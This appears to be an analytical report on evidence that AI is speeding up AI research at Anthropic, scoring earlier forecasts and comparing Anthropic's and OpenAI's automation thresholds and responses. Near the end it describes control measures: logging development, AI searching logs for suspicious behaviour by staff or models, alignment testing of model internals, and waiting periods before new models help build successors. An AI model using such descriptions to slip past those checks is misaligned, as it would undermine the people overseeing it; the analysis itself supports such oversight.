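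A surprise of this size could also mean that the measurement is wrong. Someone who believed the 4% figure, and thought METR ten times as likely to report a doubling if the acceleration was real as if it was not, should put the chance that it is real at only about 29%. If they thought METR a hundred times as likely to report it, the chance would be 81%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how far one trusts an assessment whose best evidence Anthropic redacted. Lifland and colleagues evidently trust it more than their old model, which seems reasonable given METR's access, but they acknowledge that they published in a hurry.

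Cotra calls her extrapolation naive, and it holds only if the acceleration compounds. She describes the tenfold labour uplift behind it as very uncertain, and she had not seen the unredacted assessment.

An invented example shows how much the compounding matters. At double the old pace, a year's worth of progress takes six months. If each year's worth of progress doubles the pace again, the next takes three months and the one after that six weeks. Four years' worth then takes just over 11 months, and the pace becomes infinite at 12 months. If each year's worth raises the pace by only 15%, four years' worth takes nearly 20 months, and with no further acceleration it takes 24. The first six months are identical in all three cases, so the record so far is little help in telling which one applies to Anthropic. That depends on whether the feedback can sustain itself as ideas get harder to find.

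### How earlier forecasts have turned out

The AI Futures Project publishes its revisions, which makes its forecasts the easiest to score. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. One reason for the change was that METR's time horizons were doubling about every four months, instead of the five and a half that Kokotajlo had assumed.

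In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates had hardly changed and that it felt somewhat more confident in them. By November the group expected AI to replace the researchers, a harder milestone, in 2027. Its forecasts were therefore too slow at every revision in 2026, and its confidence grew just before the largest revision. Its old *AI 2027* scenario did better, and on Lifland and colleagues' reading of METR, the acceleration is now five months ahead of that scenario.

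Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of a 1.15 to 1.3 times speedup in 2026 was probably too low compared with 1.7, but it is unclear by how much. METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup of 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be about 1.2, well within Greenblatt's range. His forecast would also be less wrong if he meant an average for the whole year, because he estimated that the speedup was still below 1.2 in April.

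Clark reports that Cotra thought AI might manage tasks of around 100 hours by the end of 2026. The longest measured time horizon in February was about 12 hours. To reach 100 hours by December, it would have to double every 3.3 months, slightly faster than the trend of doubling every four months, so the forecast was ambitious but plausible. By its own assessment, OpenAI met its September deadline for an automated research intern.

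Two forecasts about office and professional work are harder to score because neither gave a date or a level of performance. In February 2025 Todd expected reinforcement learning to reach fields such as business strategy more slowly than programming. Josh Tobin of OpenAI's Deep Research team expected his team's recipe to work for a wide range of jobs. Laboratories have since bought large numbers of office tasks, and researchers have trained models with rubrics in medicine, law and finance, so both had the direction right. Within about a year laboratories were training models on such work, but the models still did not do it as dependably as they wrote code.

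### Grounds for expecting slower progress

People who expect slower progress tend to name an obstacle rather than predict a date. The best recent evidence for an obstacle concerns models' judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its time-horizon tests in November. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

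The first of these results is important for extending reinforcement learning to new domains, because an evaluation has the same parts as a training environment. A model that cannot identify what is worth measuring in AI research will probably also struggle to identify what makes a contract good. Still, the result comes from one task with one set of judges, and METR's staff presumably want more originality than most laboratories need in a training task.

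An employee of a leading AI company gave a contrary example at the CSET workshop in July 2025. He said he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made himself. Toner and colleagues do not report how good the environments were or which fields they covered. The two results are compatible if models can produce environments in bulk once a person has decided what the environments should teach.

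Compute is the other main obstacle. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the doubling rules out the strongest version of this argument, in which extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. Progress doubled when labour sped up, even though compute grew no faster than before. He still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later, or that many of the best algorithms work only at scales that need more chips. He therefore expects full automation of AI research much sooner than he did before, but thinks an intelligence explosion is "far from inevitable". Even without one, he expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

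His argument is weaker if Anthropic also gave its researchers more chips for experiments, as Tadepalli suspects. METR foresaw no bottleneck, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Davidson added in his revision of 18 November that he takes METR's report at face value in drawing his conclusions.

A shortage of electricity would have much the same effect as a shortage of chips, since it would limit how many chips a company can run. It would slow the growth of training and experiments, but it would not directly stop better algorithms from getting more out of the chips already running, which is how a software-only acceleration would happen.

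### Why the same data leave experts divided

Participants in the CSET workshop often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds. Toner and colleagues describe four:

- **Explosion:** AI takes over a growing share of research, and each gain makes the next one come faster.
- **Fizzle:** AI takes over a growing share, but further improvements become so hard to find that capabilities level off anyway.
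- **Amdahl's law:** some activities resist automation, and the whole process can go no faster than they allow.
- **Expanding pie:** progress is fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

A doubled pace is compatible with all four forecasts. Someone who expects an explosion will see AI taking over more tasks and assume the rest will follow. Someone who expects a plateau will reply that companies have automated the tasks that are easiest to specify and grade, so rapid progress only brings the plateau sooner. Either side can explain away a good deal of contrary evidence. Toner and colleagues give the example of models' trouble using a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress might take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress might blame clumsy software.

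The two sides do expect different things later on. Because the slow steps limit the overall pace, a sustained threefold speedup would mean that less than a third of the work still went at the old speed, and a fivefold speedup would mean that less than a fifth did. The table adds this test to some of the indicators that Toner and colleagues propose.

| What to watch | Favours continued acceleration | Favours a plateau |
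|---|---|---|
| Speed of software research | Keeps rising past three to five times the old pace | Settles near its present level |
| Compute for experiments that AI designed | A rising share of the total | A small and steady share |
| Work that people do in laboratories | Shrinks, with little to replace it | Shifts to new tasks that AI cannot do |
| Tests of research ideas and strategy | Improve as quickly as coding tests did | Stay low while coding improves |

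The last row is the most informative and the hardest to fill in. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for coming up with research ideas or setting strategy. METR's new task on designing evaluations is a start. Toner and colleagues also warn that these skills may show little progress until shortly before full automation, so a poor result today is only modestly reassuring.

Participants also disagreed about what would happen outside AI companies. Some thought that AI able to do AI research would obviously be good at most other things. Others expected it to need costly data from each new field, or slow trial and error in the real world. Measuring how much data successive models need to learn an unfamiliar job would help settle this. If the amount falls steeply as AI takes over more of the research, faster AI research will also extend AI to new domains. If it stays level,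 AI research could be fully automated while models still needed lawyers to write tasks before they could learn to draft contracts.

### Company thresholds and what crossing them requires

Companies have to decide what to do before any of this is settled. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated research. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic does not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is close to this.

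The second is a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and looks likely to lead to more acceleration. The doubling is relative to both the fastest progress Anthropic sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI and the pace it would expect today without that help. Suppose that training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, so that effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, two years of growth happen in one, and effective compute grows 81-fold. If training compute still only triples that year, algorithmic efficiency has to improve 27-fold to reach the same total.

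METR's speedup figure of 1.97 for the models Anthropic had in July reflects acceleration already visible in the company's data, and a small change in method could easily have pushed it above 2. According to Brinsa, METR thought Anthropic's public report would have been more informative if it had described the speedup as roughly two instead of less than two. Anthropic also believed that AI had become a key reason the faster trend was continuing. METR therefore found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not.

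Anthropic changed its position within weeks. In its stock-market filing of 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because it only requires Anthropic to expect a doubling. But the company has not disclosed which models it meant or how much acceleration it expects, so outsiders cannot check the forecast behind the decision.

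Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plan is to:

- log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats and suspicious behaviour, by staff or by models
- fund ambitious security research
- test its models' alignment systematically, including by examining their internal workings
- report on all of this, with outside review

Anthropic recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, such as security that could withstand well-resourced states, but says it cannot commit to them on its own.

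OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the April 2025 version that the company applied to o3, sets a higher threshold than Anthropic's and requires a stricter response. Its "High" level for self-improvement is a model that helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. Its "Critical" level is either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI committed to halting further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. A company whose pace had doubled would meet Anthropic's threshold on speed but fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold one.

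Anthropic has since chosen to slow down somewhat. 凤凰网's *Anthropic主动给AI踩刹车* (2026) reports that it postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring. The company is also using the time to clean up its reinforcement learning environments. Smaller-scale research continues. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident prompted the delay.

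Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The wait could grow longer over time. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, thinks neither period is enough.

If a company finished a frontier model every four months and all its research stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12% and a 90-day wait by 75%. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model and would lose only the new model's added benefit.
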